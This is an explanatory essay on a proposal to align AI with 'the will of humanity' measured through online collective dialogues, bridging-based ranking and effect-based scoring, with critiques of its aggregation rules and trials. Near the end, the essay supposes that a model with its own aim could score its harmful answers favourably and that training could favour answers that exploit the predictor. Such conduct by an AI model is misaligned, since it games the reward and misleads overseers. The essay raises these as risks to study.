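# Deliberative Technology for Alignment: Taking the Goals of AI from Public Deliberation

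## The proposal and what it means by the will of humanity

AI alignment means making an AI system's actions fit what people want. Early researchers mostly studied how to fit them to one person's instructions or intentions. In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023), Konya, Turan and colleagues propose that the most powerful AI systems, and powerful institutions, should pursue what humanity wants. In their proposal, very large numbers of people would work out what that is by deliberating with the help of software and AI.

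The paper has eight named authors. It grew out of the Deliberative Alignment Forum, a discussion group that met for seven months from March 2023 and included Teddy Lee, a product manager at OpenAI. The lead author, Andrew Konya, founded Remesh, a company whose software lets large groups answer questions and vote on one another's answers. He also consults for the United Nations, according to *Collective Alignment*, OpenAI's programme for an online event about public input into AI. His tie to Remesh is relevant because the authors survey its software among other tools and name it, with a similar tool called Polis, as a first means of measuring what humanity wants. They describe their solutions as sketches or hypotheses, and one author, Aviv Ovadya, attached a statement of reservations.

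In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that would rate highly. All the leading laboratories use it, according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026). An AI constitution is a document that sets out the values and behaviour a developer wants from its model. Anthropic uses a current one, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), to generate training data and rank the model's responses, as Azar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*. Konya and colleagues object that small groups of experts write such documents, and that RLHF captures what people think of an answer but not what they think of its consequences. Their alternative is called "deliberative alignment". OpenAI later used the same name, in *Deliberative alignment* (2024),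 for an unrelated method of training models to reason over written safety rules.

### The argument from agency

"Deliberative Technology for Alignment" starts from the moral premise that humanity should keep, and expand, its power to choose its own future. It does not defend this premise, and says it is probably not for readers who would rather cede that power to a superior artificial intelligence.

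"Deliberative Technology for Alignment" argues that governments, companies and advanced AI all gather resources and use them to bring about some futures and not others. It uses the term "alignment target" for the range of futures that a system aims for. Whoever sets one target for all such systems, or for a single all-powerful one, in effect chooses humanity's future. If that choice belongs to humanity, then humanity must set the target. The paper concludes that the target should therefore be the will of humanity, meaning the futures that people want enough to act on. Any other target risks steering the world somewhere that people would not have taken it.

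Much of the argument depends on having a single target for everything. At present many institutions and AI systems pull in different directions, and nobody sets a common goal for them. "Deliberative Technology for Alignment" accepts a version of this point. It reserves the full will of humanity for systems that affect everyone, such as the United Nations or perhaps a superintelligence, and says a local government should answer to the people it affects. So the argument is strongest if a few AI systems come to dominate the world.

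Choosing a future is also different from receiving the one you want. A machine that correctly read everyone's wishes and carried them out would give people the future they want but leave them with nothing to decide. "Deliberative Technology for Alignment" only partly addresses this problem by tying will to voluntary action.

The larger difficulty is that people's wills conflict. A system that must take one action needs an aggregation function, a rule that turns many people's judgements into one number, and different rules can give opposite results. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI alignment, imagined a case in which a weak, confused preference of 60% of humanity loses to a strong, clear preference of 10%. Suppose that out of 100 people, 60 favour a plan at a strength of 0.1 each, 10 oppose it at a strength of 1 each, and the rest do not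 care. The plan wins a head count by 60 to 10 but loses by 10 to 6 when the strengths are added up.

Konya and colleagues candidly acknowledge that they need such a rule but decline to say which one is right. They hope that a precise account of what the rule must work on will help others find it. The last step of their argument is therefore incomplete, because without a rule the will of humanity is a collection of separate wills and a powerful system has no definite goal. Whoever chooses the rule also partly decides the future, and the public cannot choose it unless someone first decides how to count the answers. Yudkowsky conceded as much about a rival scheme: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." The argument from agency gives a good reason to consult everyone whom a powerful system will affect, but it does not by itself determine what the system should aim for.

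### From Hobbes's will to the authors' will

*Deliberative Technology for Alignment* takes its definition of will from Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher. In *Leviathan*, Hobbes describes deliberation as the series of desires, aversions, hopes and fears that passes through a person's mind until they act or give up. In that series, will is "the last appetite, or aversion, immediately adhering to the action". The passage is in chapter six, titled *Of the Interior Beginnings of Voluntary Motions* in the Standard Ebooks edition.

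Konya and colleagues broaden this idea considerably. They define a person's will as the complete set of that person's final, considered judgements about all possible futures, which would determine what the person did in any situation. The will of humanity is everyone's will taken together, including the parts that are selfish or conflict with the rest. They justify the wider scope by pointing out that technology and social organisation amplify small acts. Pressing a button can launch a rocket, so a person's will can reasonably cover far more than the movements of their body.

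Hobbes defines will more narrowly, as the act of willing one deed at one moment. If a man meant to do something and then held back, Hobbes says he had only an inclination. He holds that animals have will too, because they also waver before they act, and that a deed done from greed or lust is as voluntary as any other. He expressly rejects the older definition of will as a rational appetite. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* keeps his link between will and action but adds the careful weighing of options and outcomes that he left out. The paper openly chooses this definition to suit its purpose and does not present it as the settled view of philosophers.

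Will in this sense is the subset of preferences that result from deliberation, concern the future, and are strong enough to move someone to act on purpose. It excludes what a person lingers over while idly swiping through a social media feed. Oddly, will then depends on convenience, because a tool that makes acting easier turns more preferences into will. The authors welcome this as an expansion of human will. They speak of will rather than considered preferences partly because will connects directly to agency and partly because they find the term more inspiring.

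Values and will overlap but are not the same. A person's wish that humans stop eating animals probably comes from ethical values, while a wish for tiramisu to be widely available comes from a craving. Both wishes are part of the will, and a steak lover with qualms about slaughter may have a single wish that draws on both values and cravings.

### What people want and what they would want

People often act on false beliefs. "Deliberative Technology for Alignment" gives the example of a voter who opposes a tax law because they think it will raise their taxes, when it would lower them. Should a powerful system respect the voter's opposition, or the view they would hold if they knew the facts?

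Yudkowsky built a theory on the second answer. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky would say that Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B, because he would have asked for B with the right information. Coherent extrapolated volition applies this idea to all of humanity. An AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together, and it would act where those extrapolated wishes agree. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later summary that Yudkowsky and others edited, raises the standard to what people would want if they knew everything the AI knew and could think as fast as it does.

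Konya and colleagues treat "volition", as writers on friendly AI use the word, as more or less a synonym for will. That is wrong for Yudkowsky's 2004 essay, and the difference has practical consequences. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he wrongly thinks the diamond is in it. A vote would record his request for box A. Konya and colleagues do recognise Yudkowsky's extrapolation as a separate operation that turns a record containing mistakes into one without them. They also suggest their own partial remedy, asking about ends before means. Fred would then say that he wants the diamond, a goal that doesn't depend on his mistake about the boxes.

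Each approach has a serious drawback. Following people's observed will builds their errors into the target, which is why Yudkowsky rejected direct voting until people know enough for their decisions to match their volitions. Extrapolated volition removes the errors, in theory, but people may be unable to check the result. Yudkowsky saw this danger in ordinary life, where he held that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter, and that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition over Fred's protests. Deliberation falls somewhere between the two. People hear facts and each other's reasons before they are asked again, so they correct their own views and can refuse a correction. This will correct mistakes like Fred's more reliably than it will produce the wiser humanity Yudkowsky had in mind.

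### Measuring will

Because will can be seen only in action, Konya and colleagues require a deliberate, voluntary act to measure it. Both the person acting and whoever records the act must understand how it affects the future. The paper's example is three buttons beside a description of some future: one makes that future more likely, one makes it less likely, and one does nothing. If people know what each button does when they press one, their choices reveal their will.

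Elections meet the condition because a constitution specifies the effect of votes. Purchases meet it in part, though many are not deliberate and they reveal only which goods and services people want. An ordinary opinion poll seems to fall short because nobody has promised to act on the answers.

Deliberative Technology for Alignment offers a small proof for online voting. An AI system has two possible outputs, and each would bring about one of two described futures. When a voter approves the first description, its average score across the population rises, so the matching output gains on the other and the system becomes more likely to choose it. The vote therefore does what the organisers told the voter it would do, provided that at least one working system acts on the results. This condition is demanding, because by the paper's own standard a trial that collects thousands of votes with no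 commitment to use them has measured opinion but not yet will. The proof also relies on simple averaging, one of the rules that the paper leaves undecided.

The will matrix records all this in a table with a row for each person and a column for each item. An item can be almost anything that describes a feature of a possible future. The paper's examples include "Keep global temperature under 15°C", the answer "To never starve" to a question about what people want for their children, and a virtual-reality tour of a new design for a city. Each cell holds a number for how much that person wants what the item describes.

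A possible future is scored for one person by multiplying how much they want each item by how far that future fulfils it, then adding the results. Suppose someone gives the temperature item a weight of 1 and tiramisu a weight of 0.2. A future with a cool planet and no tiramisu scores 1. One that gets only 0.3 of the way on temperature but has tiramisu everywhere scores 0.5. The sum treats every want as separate, which can mislead. For example, someone may oppose nuclear reactors only because they believe reactors cause cancer. The table doesn't record that reason, so a future with harmless reactors would still lose points. "Deliberative Technology for Alignment" acknowledges this weakness and suggests that a network linking means to ends may eventually have to replace the table.

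Nobody could fill in the whole will matrix. Suppose each person on Earth contributed one item, giving about eight billion columns, and each judgement took ten seconds. Even working without sleep, each person would need more than 30 lifetimes to judge every item, and people would meanwhile be born, die and change their minds. Any will matrix in use must therefore consist mostly of estimates. For example, someone who agrees that dogs are man's best friend, and that nobody should harm people's friends, would presumably agree that nobody should harm dogs. This is also extrapolation, though far more modest than Yudkowsky's, since it predicts what people would answer now, not what improved versions of them would answer.

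### The five parts of an alignment system

An alignment system is any institution or AI that chooses actions by how well their predicted effects fit what a population wants. Konya and colleagues divide the task into five parts, which a democratic government already performs after a fashion:

1. It measures will, directly through elections and indirectly through polls.
2. Its legislature lists possible actions, in the form of laws it could pass.
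3. It commissions studies to predict what those laws would do.
4. Legislators assess how well the predicted effects fit what their constituents want. Most of this happens in their heads.
5. The legislature picks the best option and the executive carries it out, under the supervision of the courts.

Deliberative Technology for Alignment also expresses this as a formula. For each possible action, the formula multiplies the probability of each state the world might then be in by how well that state fits the measured will, and adds up the results over all future times. The best action has the highest total. The simplest version measures every state against what people want today. Its sum never ends and gives the distant future as much weight as tomorrow, so the total can be infinite for several actions, which the formula then can't rank. An appendix adds a discount for later times and terms for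 what people wanted in the past and may want in the future.

"Deliberative Technology for Alignment" cites approval ratings of around 20% for the United States Congress as a sign that democracies fail to follow their citizens' will. This is weak evidence, because a divided public might dislike its legislature however faithfully the members tried to represent it. The paper also estimates that about 5 of the 20 terawatts of power that humanity uses go to purposes it wants. The estimate assumes that the share is 60% in liberal democracies, 30% in electoral democracies and less elsewhere, so it reflects guesses about political systems more than any measurement.

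The five-part scheme is more useful for comparing unlike systems. RLHF fits a shortened form of it, in which people judge the model's outputs directly. This combines predicting effects and assessing fit into one step and leaves out consequences beyond the answer itself. The measuring also has to suit the system that will use it. A parliament passes a few lasting laws at a time and mainly needs to know where people agree on collective questions. An AI agent might take millions of actions a minute, some of them affecting a single person. For such an agent, "Deliberative Technology for Alignment" calls for the widest possible range of items, including ones people disagree on, because disagreement helps show the limits of acceptable action.

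## How collective dialogues and bridging-based ranking find what people agree on

A will matrix needs judgements from very large numbers of people, but close discussion works only in small groups. On a jury, everyone can hear and reply to everyone else. In a group of a few hundred, people write more than any one of them can read, and a moderator can no longer follow every idea. Konya and colleagues describe a trade-off between scale and richness, meaning the depth, empathy and open-endedness of the exchange. Juries hold about 10 people, citizens' assemblies about 100 and online systems 10,000 or more, and the exchange becomes shallower at each step. Konya and colleagues call all these processes and tools "deliberative technology".

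Two methods work with groups of around 100 people. In Deliberative Polling, which James Fishkin developed in the late 1980s, organisers poll a random sample, bring participants together for a weekend of small-group discussion and questions to experts, and then poll them again. The change in their answers is an estimate of how public opinion would shift if people knew more. A citizens' assembly chooses its members by lottery, meets for five to thirty days over weeks or months, and writes recommendations. In Ireland, 64% of one assembly supported abortion without restriction up to 12 weeks, and in May 2018 66.4% of voters repealed the constitutional amendment that had made abortion largely illegal. Konya and colleagues took the similar results as a sign that the assembly was a reasonable proxy for an informed public. But the two votes were on different questions, and campaigners had used the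 assembly's report before the referendum, so the public vote was not an independent check.

Any number of people can join an online forum, but some are heard more than others. On Reddit, comments that win votes move up the page, where more people see them and vote for them. Jokes do well there. Kialo, a forum built for debate, arranges claims for and against a proposition in a tree, and most readers see only the claims near the top.

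Collective response systems try to share out attention more fairly. People answer a question in their own words and then vote on other people's answers that the software selects. In Allourideas, an early example, voters choose between two answers at a time. This produces a ranking but cannot distinguish someone who likes every answer from someone who dislikes them all. Psi keeps some live conversation. Small groups discuss and vote on recorded answers, and the winning answers advance to the next round until every group is discussing the same few.

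### Polis and Remesh

Polis is free, open-source software. Participants can write as many short statements as they like and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's, one at a time, usually over several weeks. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) explain in *Polis* how the software picks the next statement. It favours statements that have support, that few people pass on, and that help to show where a voter stands. To boost new statements, one part of the formula multiplies a statement's priority by 81 when it has no votes and by 4 when it has 15. The multiplier approaches 1 as the statement gets more votes.

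The software then records the votes in a table and reduces it to a two-dimensional map on which people who vote alike appear close together. It fills each blank in the table with the average vote on that statement and leaves out anyone who has voted fewer than seven times. It divides the map into two to five opinion groups, choosing the number that separates people most clearly. Its report lists the statements that distinguish each group and those that all the groups support.

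Remesh usually runs as a live, moderated event, which the company calls a collective dialogue. Each participant writes one answer to each question and spends the rest of the time voting. The software picks answers at random with equal probability, and asks for equal numbers of agreement votes and choices between pairs of answers. It reports results by age, religion, political party and other characteristics that participants give when they join, whereas Polis groups participants by how they vote.

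Polis and Remesh give influence to different people. A Polis user can cast hundreds of votes, so the people who stay longest supply much of the data. Remesh participants contribute more equally, but the moderator has more influence because they write the questions and decide what to pursue.

Governments and the United Nations have used both. In 2015 Taiwanese ministries asked vTaiwan, a public consultation project, to consider how to regulate Uber. Participants in its Polis conversation began in two opposed camps, but several statements won support from both. According to Konya and colleagues, Audrey Tang, who led the process and later became digital minister, took those statements into talks with Uber and taxi drivers, and new regulations followed. In Libya, the UN adviser Stephanie Williams used Remesh to consult members of the public from both sides of the civil conflict while their military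 leaders negotiated. The leaders agreed a ceasefire a week after the first dialogue, but the formal talks were already under way, so the timing does not show that the dialogue caused it.

### One round, from question to results

In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) used Remesh to write guidelines for AI assistants. They asked participants, for example, how an assistant should handle requests for vaccine information when doctors have reached no consensus. Before a question like this, the moderator gives participants some background. Each person types an answer, votes on whether they agree with other people's answers, and then sees pairs of answers and picks the one they prefer in each.

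A live round takes a few minutes. At the end, participants see what share of the group agrees with their answer, and a few answers chosen so that everyone should find at least one they like more than most other answers. The moderator sees the common topics and the level of agreement in each demographic group, and can either move to the next planned question or ask about something unexpected. Participants never speak directly to each other, which is one reason to doubt that this is full deliberation.

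The vaccine question drew answers from 273 people. One answer was to give people all available information and refer them to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Another was to say that there is a debate and set out the arguments. Both had 55% agreement overall, so a simple count would treat them as equal. But agreement with the CDC answer ranged from 46% among people under 34 to 63% among those over 55, while agreement with the debate answer was 55% or 56% in every age group.

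### Estimating the votes that nobody cast

Most of the votes behind such percentages are estimates. If everyone writes one answer, the number of possible votes is the square of the number of participants, but the number of votes cast grows only in proportion to the number of participants. If each person casts 30 votes, a thousand people cast 30,000 of a million possible votes, or 3%. Ten thousand people cast 300,000 of 100 million, or 0.3%.

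In both cases the average answer still gets 30 votes. That gives a rough estimate of its total support, with a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. But a group that makes up a tenth of the participants supplies only about three of those votes, which is little evidence for comparing its support with that of other groups.

Elicitation inference means using a model to estimate missing votes from the ones people cast. Konya, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Elicitation Inference Optimization for Multi-Principal-Agent Alignment*, combined a language model with a latent factor model, a technique also used to recommend films. The latent factor model assigns a few numbers to each person and each answer, then adjusts them until combining a person's numbers with an answer's numbers reproduces the known votes. The same calculation then predicts the missing votes. The language model adds information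 from the wording, so votes on similar answers can improve predictions for an answer with few votes. Konya and colleagues reported that the number of votes needed from each person stays constant as the numbers of people and answers grow.

The estimates are most likely to misrepresent people whose views don't fit the usual patterns. If a voter has so far agreed with most young liberals, the model will predict that their remaining votes match a typical young liberal's, even if they differ on the question at issue. Small groups are also at risk of being misrepresented because the model has few of their votes to learn from.

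The best check on the model's predictions is to have every participant vote on every final statement, as Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) did in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*. This catches statements that the model wrongly predicted would be popular, but not those it wrongly predicted would be unpopular, because those never reach the final vote.

Polis avoids part of this problem because it measures agreement between groups using only the votes people actually cast. It fills in missing votes only to place people on the map and assign them to groups.

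### Ranking by agreement across groups

Bridging-based ranking orders statements by their support across differing groups instead of their total support. The Remesh trials mainly used max-min bridging agreement, which is a statement's level of support in the group that supports it least. A statement supported by 80% of one group, 75% of another and 40% of a third scores 40%.

Polis scores a statement by multiplying together the levels of support it has in each group. Small and colleagues call the result group-aware consensus, while *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) calls it group-informed consensus. The software calculates each group's support by dividing the number of "agree" votes plus 1 by the total number of votes plus 2. A statement that nobody in the group has voted on therefore starts at one half, and a single "agree" vote raises it to two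 thirds rather than 100%.

*Deliberative Technology for Alignment* describes Polis as always using two groups, but the Polis developers' own paper allows up to five. A statement with 80% support in every group scores 0.64 with two groups and only 0.33 with five, so scores from conversations with different numbers of groups are not comparable.

In the following example, one group has 80% of the participants and the other has 20%. The example leaves out Polis's adjustments, which hardly matter when hundreds of people have voted.

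| Statement | Support in larger group | Support in smaller group | Total support | Product | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30% | 78% | 0.27 | 30% |
| B | 70% | 68% | 69.6% | 0.476 | 68% |
| C | 95% | 60% | 88% | 0.57 | 60% |

Total support ranks the statements C, A, B. The product ranks them C, B, A, and max-min ranks them B, C, A. Both bridging measures put A last because most of the smaller group rejects it, but only max-min puts B first. With 1,000 participants, choosing B over C loses 200 supporters in the larger group and gains 16 in the smaller one. Max-min still ranks B above C because it depends only on the level of support in the least favourable group, regardless of how many people each group contains.

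Bridging is a family of aggregation functions, so using it still requires choosing one. In an appendix to the policy trials, Konya and colleagues give a formula that covers the range. It takes a weighted average of the groups' support, where each group's weight is e^(α(b − a)) × s^β. Here a is the group's support, b is the lowest support in any group, and s is the group's share of the population. Setting α to 0 and β to 1 gives total support. As α grows very large with β at 0, the result approaches max-min. In the example above, with β at 0, C leads until α reaches about 3, and B leads after that. Konya and colleagues leave open which setting is right and say it may depend on the situation.

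### What bridging leaves out

A ranking can find agreement only between groups that someone has defined. In the policy trials, the organisers chose the groups, and each had to contain at least 100 people. The groups for race were white, Black and "other". Hispanic people made up about 7% of the participants, compared with 19% of the US population, and had no score of their own. Polis derives its groups from the votes, so the organisers cannot choose to leave one out, but it forms at most five groups and may absorb a small minority into a larger one.

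Bridging also discards the disagreements that Konya and colleagues want an AI agent to take into account. If a community is split over a decision it cannot avoid, a list of points everyone accepts will not settle it. And people agree more easily on vague statements than specific ones. Konya and colleagues warn that ranking by agreement alone may favour bland statements, and suggest adding a measure of how concrete each statement is.

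*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) compared max-min bridging with other ways of choosing a short list of opinions. It used Remesh data on six questions about protest, with 105 to 307 US participants per question. One alternative was to choose the opinions with the most approvals, and another was to apply rules of proportional representation. Under the basic version of these rules, if five opinions are chosen for 300 people, any 60 people who all approve of the same opinion must include at least one person who approves of an opinion on the list.

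No method was best on every measure. Choosing the most approved opinions was no better than choosing at random, and sometimes worse, at giving each participant an opinion they approved of. Bridging consistently did better on this measure than choosing the most approved opinions, but it usually did worse than the proportional rules when the list was short. It scored highest on agreement across political groups, which it maximises, and it needed data on participants' political leanings. The best compromise for very short lists was the authors' own proportional rule, which adds a preference for variety.

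This is good evidence that a list of common ground is a poor summary of everything a group thinks. The evidence about bridging is weaker. Hafid and colleagues used inferred votes, which they rounded to yes or no. They repeated the comparison with complete votes from a British study but had to leave bridging out because the public data did not include political leanings.

### Trials with the US public and with peacebuilders

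The 2023 policy trials covered medical advice, wars and conflicts, and vaccines. Each run took about two weeks, involved at least 1,500 US participants, and produced about 5,000 written answers and nearly 100,000 votes. Recruiting participants cost between $9,544 and $12,000 per run, excluding the organisers' time.

The organisers first collected views from 250 to 300 people in a dialogue. Software selected the answers with the highest max-min agreement, and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language model at the time, turned them into 30 to 40 draft clauses. The organisers chose 7 to 15 of these. Experts from the organisers' personal networks revised the draft, another 250 to 300 people commented on it, and the organisers revised it again. Finally, 1,000 people read arguments for and against the policy and voted on it.

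The medical policy had 75% support overall and 70% in the least supportive demographic group. The figures were 78% and 72% for the vaccine policy, and 81% and 75% for the policy on wars and conflicts. Although vaccines are a divisive subject in the United States, 72% of Republicans and 87% of Democrats supported the vaccine policy.

These figures show that the process can produce guidelines that most people in each measured group accept. They don't show that people would prefer these guidelines to ones written another way, because participants voted on only one policy. Many clauses were also easy to accept, such as telling users that the assistant is not a doctor, which 81% supported. The clause on ranking medical sources by reliability, which doctors had asked for, got only 64%. The organisers made many of the important choices, including how to word the questions and which clauses to select.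 The sample was also more enthusiastic about AI than the US public.

Konya and colleagues tested the method under harder conditions between April and July 2024, during the war in Gaza. They worked with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of peacebuilding organisations, and more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders took part. Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel first held separate dialogues about their values, their hopes and what they would not tolerate. The organisers shared points of agreement from these dialogues to build trust, then brought all three groups into a joint dialogue of about 120 people in Hebrew, Arabic and English.

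For the joint dialogue, the team used a second bridging method alongside max-min, because max-min can reject a statement due to one bad estimate for one subgroup. The second method came from Community Notes, the feature on the social network X that lets users add context to posts. It models each vote as the sum of four parts: how readily people agree in general, how readily this voter agrees, how widely the statement appeals, and how well the voter's political slant matches the statement's. The third part measures appeal that does not depend on political slant. A statement could advance if it scored well on either method. A language model then combined similar statements, and reviewers from both sides checked the wording before the final vote.

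Participants agreed on five demands to world leaders, each with at least 90% support in every group. They ranked "An immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages" first, so they agreed on more than bland statements. Five messages to people in the region had at least 84% support in every group. Support was lowest for a call to end the occupation and the expansion of settlements, and highest, at 96%, for recognising both peoples' right to self-determination.

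Max-min compares percentages within each group, so no side could gain influence by sending more people. But the participants were peacebuilders who had chosen to take part, and the published results are only a selection, which includes statements meant for outside audiences. The 84% is therefore the lowest agreement among the published statements, and it is weak evidence of what the Israeli and Palestinian publics would accept.

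## How the result would steer an AI system

Once there is a record of what people want, an AI system still needs a way to choose actions by it. For a language model, an action is usually an answer, and Konya and colleagues describe one way to choose between answers:

1. The model produces several possible answers to a request.
2. A language model predicts, in words, what effect each answer would have on the future.
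3. A language model scores how well that effect fits each item in the will matrix, from -1 (it goes directly against the item) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (it fits perfectly).
4. Software multiplies each score by the public's support for the item and adds up the results.
5. The answer with the highest total wins.

The score of a possible answer y is score(y) = Σ_j W_j × e_j(y), where W_j is the public's support for item j on a scale from -1 to 1, and e_j(y) is how well the predicted effect of y fits that item. An answer gains points for bringing about what people want and for preventing what they oppose, because the product of two negative numbers is positive.

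The procedure could run each time the model answers, but this would take a lot of computation, since 10 possible answers and 1,000 items would require 10 predictions and 10,000 scores for a single request. It could instead run during training, with the total as the reward, so that the model learns to produce high-scoring answers without repeating the calculation for each request.

This formula simplifies the ideal one, which weighs every possible future by its probability. It uses only one predicted effect for each answer. If an answer will probably help but has a 1% chance of killing someone, a prediction of the most likely result may leave out that risk.

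### A worked example

Suppose three people vote on two items. Item 1 is "People get quick answers about their health". Two people want it and one opposes it, so its average support is (1 + 1 - 1)/3, or 1/3. Item 2 is "Nobody comes to harm through bad advice". All three want it, so its average support is 1. A user then describes some symptoms. Answer A gives a confident diagnosis, while answer B lists some possibilities and recommends seeing a doctor.

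| Answer | Fit with item 1 | Fit with item 2 | Total, item 1 entered once | Total, item 1 entered six times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | -0.5 | -0.23 | 1.1 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 1.0 |

B wins comfortably when each item appears once. If people enter item 1 six times in different words, A wins, even though nobody has changed their mind. Dividing the totals by the number of items, as Konya and colleagues do in an appendix, doesn't change the winner, because it shrinks both totals in the same proportion.

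The procedure therefore needs an aggregation function for combining items as well as a rule for combining people's votes. Konya and colleagues do not specify that function either, and note that existing work on combining people's preferences does not directly cover it.

The two choices also affect each other. With average support, A needs six copies of item 1 to win. Under majority rule, item 1 would count as fully supported, with a weight of 1, so two copies would be enough. If only the least satisfied person's vote counted, item 1 would have a weight of -1, so no number of copies could make A win.

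### Resistance to duplicates

In voting theory, a rule is independent of clones if adding a copy of a candidate does not change who wins. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang proved in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) that standard RLHF lacks a version of this property. RLHF ranks answers by their average win rates, or how often people prefer an answer when they compare it with each of the others.

Suppose 70% of people prefer answer X to Y, 60% prefer X to Z, and 80% prefer Y to Z. X wins 65% of its comparisons on average and Y wins 55%. If the data contain three copies of Z instead of one, X's average falls to 62.5% and Y's rises to 67.5%, so Y overtakes X.

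Procaccia and colleagues correct for this by giving less weight to answers that are similar to others. They represent each answer as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together, and weight it by the share of the space nearer to it than to any other answer. Near-duplicates then roughly split one weight between them. To illustrate the problem, they had a small OpenAI model write descriptions of Paris and simulate raters who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-duplicates moved the highest reward from romance to art under the standard method, but barely changed the rewards under the weighted one. The researchers constructed this case and did not measure how common such duplicates are in practice.

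The same idea could protect the will matrix by making six wordings of one wish share a single weight. But someone must decide what counts as a duplicate. Similar wording is an imperfect guide, because adding "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning. Hafid and colleagues instead treat two opinions as close if much the same people approve of both. By that test, clean air and safe schools would be duplicates if everyone wanted both. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025) gives a similar example from elections, where two extremists from opposite ends of politics count as clones because every voter ranks them last.

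Procaccia and colleagues also proved that when raters only choose between pairs of answers, no method can always recover the population's average preference, even with unlimited data and only two raters. If one person strongly prefers X and another strongly prefers Y, their choices split about evenly whichever preference is stronger, but the average favours the answer preferred more strongly. Anyone who wants to average the strength of people's preferences must therefore measure strength in some other way.

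### Judging outcomes instead of answers

In RLHF, the model that learns to predict people's ratings is reliable only for answers similar to the ones they rated. Konya and colleagues argue that a judgement about an outcome applies more widely. If people want patients to survive, that wish applies both to a chatbot's advice and to an AI agent's decision to call an ambulance, so nobody has to rate the two separately.

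Ratings also mix what people want with what they expect to happen. *Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who is rating answers to someone in a health crisis. She wants the person to survive, but she isn't a doctor, so she may choose an answer that makes survival less likely. The paper models her approval of an action by multiplying how much she wants each possible future by how much she thinks the action changes its probability, then adding up the results. Averaging many people's ratings therefore averages their mistaken predictions too. If people judge only the outcomes, someone better informed can supply the predictions.

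This is an advantage where the public knows little about what works. But the score is only as reliable as the predictions. A person who rates an answer directly may notice that it is dangerous, but the 2023 procedure does not require anyone to look at the answer. Training could make this problem worse, because it would favour any answer whose predicted effects sounded good, including answers that exploited weaknesses in the predictor.

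People also care how an AI system achieves a result. A comforting lie might score well if the items covered only outcomes. The will matrix can include statements of values, but a description of an answer's effects may leave out that the answer is a lie.

Konya and colleagues tried the procedure in 2023 on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI models that have since been far surpassed. In one test, GPT-3.5 answered questions about taking LSD, suicide and the morality of abortion. It refused to give instructions for the first two and described both sides of the abortion debate. It then predicted the effects of its answers and scored them against a few example items. In another test, GPT-4 predicted an answer's effect and scored it against three items. These tests illustrate that language models can carry out the steps, but do not establish that the predictions or scores are accurate.

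### Would a better model align itself better?

Konya and colleagues suggest that a single model could answer users, predict the effects of its answers, estimate missing votes and score the fit. As the model improved, its predictions and scores would improve too, so oversight would keep up with its abilities. They also expect that training it to predict effects would make it more capable in general. They call this "rational conjecture" and say it needs experiments.

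One objection is that the model's errors would also affect the scoring. Suppose a model's training data wrongly described two medicines as safe to take together. The model might recommend the combination, predict that the patient will recover, and give its own recommendation a high score. A more capable model should make fewer mistakes of this kind, but those that remained would be the hardest for the procedure to catch. Greater ability also doesn't guarantee honest scoring. If a model pursued an aim of its own, a better understanding of consequences would help it describe harmful answers favourably.

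The 2023 proposal allows a separate model to do the predicting. This should catch errors that the two models do not share, but improving the first model would no longer automatically improve its oversight.

### Chain of Alignment

*Chain of Alignment* tested a version of the idea that used human experts instead of the language model's predictions. It covered three kinds of mental-health request: general information, non-urgent problems, and emergencies in which someone might be seriously harmed. For each kind, the team recruited about 600 members of the US public and 7 mental-health experts.

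About 300 of the participants discussed what a chatbot should achieve, what it should avoid and what values should limit how it pursues those aims. They wrote more than 1,000 statements, each of which received about 10 votes, and a model estimated the missing votes. GPT-4 turned the statements with the highest max-min bridging agreement into draft objectives, which the experts revised. Another 300 or so people then voted on the objectives. The team kept those with more than 75% support overall and more than 66% in every demographic group measured, thresholds that it calls somewhat arbitrary. Each final set had 5 to 7 good outcomes, 5 to 7 bad outcomes and 5 to 7 values.

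Support for the sets as a whole was between 96% and 98%, and at least 92% in every group. An earlier mental-health policy from a similar process had 76% support.

The experts then helped write 9 to 27 rules for each kind of request. They judged whether each rule would help, hurt or not affect each objective. A rule's weight is the share of experts who expected it to help minus the share who expected it to hurt, averaged over all the objectives. The weights ranged from 0.13 to 0.65, with an average of 0.35. This average is fairly modest, but a rule written to serve one objective may have no effect on most of the others, which would lower its weight.

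The language model GPT-4o rated how well an answer followed each rule, from -1 to 1, and software took the weighted average of the ratings. For example, if an answer scores 1 on a rule with a weight of 0.6 and -0.5 on a rule with a weight of 0.2, its overall score is (0.6 - 0.1)/0.8, or about 0.63. A score made by checking an answer against written rules is called a rule-based reward.

Experts also judged 65 answers directly against the objectives. The correlation between their ratings and the rule-based reward was 0.841, where 1 would be perfect agreement. With so few answers, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.75 to 0.90. Given one answer that the experts considered aligned and one that they did not, the reward would be higher for the aligned answer 96.4% of the time (an AUC of 0.964).

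The rules' weights contributed little to this result, since the correlation was still 0.833 when every rule counted equally. The experts' personal support for a rule was a poor predictor of its usefulness in scoring answers, with an average correlation of -0.17. Their judgement of how far the rule would serve the objectives was a somewhat better predictor, at 0.23. This fits the argument for asking about effects instead of approval, but the evidence is weak because there were so few rules.

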